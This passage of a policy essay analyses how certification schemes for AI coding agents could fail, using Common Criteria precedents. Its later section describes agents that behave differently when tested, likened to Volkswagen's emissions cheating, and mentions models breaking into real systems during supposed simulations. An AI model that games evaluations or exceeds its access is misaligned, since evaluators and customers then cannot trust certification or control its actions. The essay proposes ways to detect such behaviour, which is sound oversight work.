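A vendor could easily repeat this with a coding agent. It might get the agent certified in an isolated environment without internet access, while customers give the agent passwords to live systems. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's account of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong, describes a subtler version in which the vendor makes security functions the customer's responsibility. If the evaluation assumes that customers will restrict the agent's permissions, it won't cover an access token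 with too many permissions, like the one at PocketOS.

Buyers can spot this problem by comparing the certified set-up with the product's default settings. Patel suggests requiring a command that shows users whether a product is in its certified configuration. Some vendors already supply such tools, so the cost should be modest, but the command wouldn't fix any problem it revealed. The Ware task force recommended inspecting each installation as well. At a hypothetical $5,000 per visit, visiting 1,000 customers would cost $5 million, so inspections make sense only where an agent can reach critical systems.

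### Paperwork in place of tests

*Assurance and Sustainability* includes a photograph of two hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. Both have the same model name, but a nurse increases the dose by pressing 2 on one and 5 on the other. According to the chapter, the FDA's engineers had about half a day for each device, reviewed documents without seeing the pump itself, and were not responsible for assessing ease of use.

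Critics made a similar complaint about the Common Criteria. In Route Fifty's *Under attack*, Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security research and training organisation, said evaluators were "testing the paperwork". GAO's figures suggest he exaggerated, because evaluators did find flaws in the software. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made a narrower criticism that holds up better. He argued that even a strict evaluation gave buyers confidence in a product's specification but not in its code.

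Committees writing standards for coding agents will be tempted to rely on paperwork because it is easier to agree on. Members could probably agree within a few meetings that every vendor needs a testing policy, but they might spend a year arguing about when an agent should ask before deleting a file. Readers can check a draft for this problem by counting how many of its requirements a laboratory could test by running the agent. If only ten out of a hundred can be tested this way, the certificate will mostly cover the vendor's documents rather than the agent's behavior.

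Behavioural tests would cost more, though perhaps not much more. Suppose a standard lists 20 dangerous actions, and a laboratory gives the agent 300 chances to take each one. As in the earlier example of planted errors, a perfect score would suggest a failure rate below 1%. At $5 a run, the bill is

20 × 300 × $5 = $30,000

for each version. The larger expense would be paying experts to write the tests, keep them secret and replace them when they leak.

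### Laboratories that compete to be lenient

In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany thought a French design for digital tachographs was insecure and opposed it. Tachographs record how long truck drivers have been at the wheel. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. The British government then had to either accept the design or publicly question a laboratory it had licensed, and it accepted the design.

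Vendors can use this competition more simply by switching evaluators. Shapiro said that some were "walking down the street to a second evaluator" when the first refused what they wanted. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and reported that stricter laboratories complained of losing business. Ross Anderson co-wrote the Murdoch article, the paper with Fuloria and the textbook, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation, though Shapiro's remarks are a separate source.

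Competition among certifiers doesn't always lower standards. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which a product's owner picks a certifier, the certifier may ask for changes, and customers decide whether to buy. Owners usually look for the certifier that demands the least. The result can be better when certifiers care more about users than the owner does, as environmental groups may when they certify products as sustainable.

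For coding agents, the first signs of trouble would probably be vendors switching laboratories mid-evaluation, or a laboratory that almost never asks for fixes. The scheme's managers could test for leniency by secretly sending every laboratory the same agent with known faults. If there were ten laboratories, testing each once a year at $50,000 per test would cost $500,000, or $5,000 per certificate if the scheme issued 100 a year. Managers could also assign laboratories instead of letting vendors choose, which would remove the incentive to please vendors but weaken the pressure to keep prices down.

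### "Common Criteria Evaluated"

British banks described the terminals where shoppers typed their PINs as "Common Criteria Evaluated". Under the requirements, tampering with a terminal should cost a criminal at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case of one model, the Ingenico i3300, and hook a paperclip onto a wire carrying unencrypted card details and PINs.

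A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminals, but no government body had reviewed its work and issued a certificate. Few shoppers could have known the difference between an evaluated terminal and a certified one. The banks' trade association kept the report and the laboratory's name secret. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the Common Criteria, said it wasn't responsible for the terminals because they were "evaluated", not "certified".

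Vendors of coding agents could claim compliance long before there is a standard. A company could say today that its agent "follows federal incident practices", although nobody certifies compliance with them. Buyers should be suspicious of any claim that lacks a certificate number, a version and the name of a laboratory.

A public register would let customers check these details, and the scheme's owner could sue companies that misuse its name. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that customers can make an informed choice only when they can see the criteria and the evidence behind a claim. A register needs only a small staff. Publishing the evidence is riskier, because a detailed report on an agent's weaknesses would also help attackers, so some findings would have to stay private until the vendor had fixed the problems.

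### Who pays when a certified product fails

When customers disputed card payments, some banks replied that the correct PIN had been used, so the customer must have been careless or dishonest. Murdoch and colleagues, who had worked on such cases, say that banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence but often refused to disclose the reports, so the customer's experts couldn't check what the laboratory had examined.

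Anderson and Fuloria argue that this also weakened security, because a bank that can pass its losses to customers has less reason to prevent them. They note that British card fraud rose by half in the three years after chip-and-PIN cards arrived. The incentive is real, but the increase doesn't prove their point, because online shopping was also growing then.

Putting too much liability on the buyer can also leave a certified product with few buyers. European law presumed that signatures made with certain certified electronic devices were valid. Anyone who bought one risked having to honour every signature it appeared to have made, even a forged one. Businesses and consumers mostly declined to buy them.

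A vendor whose agent deletes a customer's database might point to its certificate as proof that it took reasonable care. If the customer is a software company, it might then cite the same certificate to its own clients. The clearest sign of this failure would be a law or standard contract that protects certified vendors from claims. Legislators could instead let courts treat a certificate as one piece of evidence and require vendors to give the full certification report to anyone who sues. Certificates would then be worth less to vendors, so fewer would apply voluntarily, and those that did might still pay high insurance premiums.

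### Certificates for old versions

Common Criteria certificates usually last five years, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). A vendor that updates its coding agent every two months would release 30 versions in that time. As the earlier pricing example showed, even if the vendor paid for a full evaluation of every release, its latest certificate would be for a version six releases old.

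Old certificates matter because researchers keep finding flaws in certified products. Microsoft got Windows Server 2003 certified at EAL4+ in February 2008 and had to release a critical security patch that October. Janovsky and colleagues found that 59% of the vulnerabilities in their sample became public after the product was certified. Patel explains that when a patch is released, a customer must either install it and leave the certified version or keep a certified product with a known flaw.

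Vendors can ask for an official update to the certificate, but this process has a poor record. Janovsky and colleagues studied 25 such updates for products in which vulnerabilities had appeared. One update fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified, three years earlier. Several others relied on the claim that a flaw was outside the certified part of the product, and the reasons were in a confidential report.

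Many coding agents run on their vendors' servers, which makes the problem worse. A vendor can replace the model overnight, and customers may have no way to keep the certified version. Patel sees two possible approaches for software that changes continuously: certify the vendor's process and spot-check some versions, or certify a small core that rarely changes. He thinks neither is ready to use.

A simpler rule would end an agent's certificate whenever its model changes, unless the new model passes the agreed tests within, say, two weeks. Each release would then cost the vendor the $30,000 in the example above, plus the laboratory's fee. An agent could also lose its certificate in the middle of a customer's project. Without such a rule, buyers can at least count the releases between the certified version and the one on sale.

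### Protection against the wrong attack

American standards for high-security locks required a lock to resist picking for a set time. They did not cover "bumping", in which a burglar inserts a specially cut key and taps it so that the pins jump out of the way. Most high-security locks turned out to be easy to open with bumping and similar methods. Anderson and Fuloria say that the lock makers had in effect written the standards themselves and chosen threats they could handle.

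Standards can be hard to change even after a new attack is widely known. *Assurance and Sustainability* reports that insurers' laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, while American laboratories seem reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits. The Orange Book had the related problem of pushing vendors towards access controls that most customers never wanted.

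A committee starting work on coding agents today would naturally focus on deleted databases and instructions hidden in files. If it didn't publish until 2031, agents would by then be doing much longer tasks and probably causing different kinds of damage. One useful measure would be the share of each year's reported incidents that no requirement in the standard addresses. A set of attack tests that every product passes would be another warning sign.

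The committee could put lasting requirements in the main text, such as keeping backups out of the agent's reach, and list specific attacks in an annex that a small group revises every six months. Murdoch and colleagues also suggest recertifying products when criminals learn to do something new. Both ideas would give vendors less notice and more tests to pay for. They would also give the small group a lot of power over the market, so vendors would compete for seats on it.

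### Agents that behave differently when tested

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Independent researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust while driving.

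The Volkswagen case is a weaker precedent than the others in this section because the company's engineers wrote the software to cheat. A coding agent could acquire similar behaviour during training without anyone intending it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee. That makes the risk more serious, but nobody has yet shown that a certified agent passed its tests by cheating.

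Mistaking real work for a test can also cause harm, as it did when Anthropic's models broke into real systems during supposed simulations.

The best way to detect whether an agent behaves differently when tested is to compare its behavior in tests and in ordinary use, as researchers did with Volkswagen's cars. Suppose an agent ignores an instruction once in 1,000 test tasks and ten times in 1,000 similar tasks for customers. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. Investigators would then need to find out whether the agent had detected the tests or the customers' tasks were harder.

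If an expert needed 15 minutes to review each customer task, reviewing 1,000 tasks would take 250 hours and cost $25,000 at $100 an hour. Getting permission would be harder, because the records would contain customers' private code. A scheme could pay some customers to take part, although those who agreed might not be typical.

### Which failures are most likely

The percentages below are judgements based on these cases. Each is the chance that a problem becomes common, and not just an isolated scandal, within three years of certification becoming routine.

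| Rank | Failure | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certificates for old versions | 95% | Vendors release agents much faster than laboratories can evaluate them |
| 2 | Certificates for part of a product | 85% | A narrow evaluation is cheaper, and the vendor usually proposes its limits |
| 3 | Misleading labels | 75% | A vendor can use one without paying a laboratory |
| 4 | Paperwork in place of tests | 65% | Committees can agree on documents sooner than on behaviour |
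| 5 | Protection against the wrong attack | 55% | Agents and attacks change quickly, but a committee could update its tests |
| 6 | Lenient laboratories | 50% | It depends on whether vendors choose and pay them |
| 7 | Different behaviour when tested | 40% | The technical risk is growing, but the precedent is weak |
| 8 | Certificates that shift liability | 35% | Courts or legislators would have to allow it, and large customers can refuse |

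The estimate for different behaviour when tested is the least certain, and anything from 15% to 70% would be defensible. Liability comes last partly because many buyers of coding agents are businesses with lawyers, unlike the bank customers who lost disputes over their cards. Anderson and Fuloria similarly expected certification to work better for industrial control systems because plant owners understand their equipment and pay for its failures. Small companies that buy coding agents have less bargaining power, so their risk is higher.

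When a committee sets its priorities, it should consider how hard each failure is to detect and whether it weakens other remedies, as well as how likely it is. If vendors have to publish version numbers, customers can easily notice an old certificate and decide how much to trust it. An agent that behaves well only during tests would be much harder to catch. It would also undermine the remedies for paperwork and old versions, because both rely on running the agent in a laboratory. The committee should therefore fund checks on real use from the start, even though this failure ranks only seventh in likelihood.
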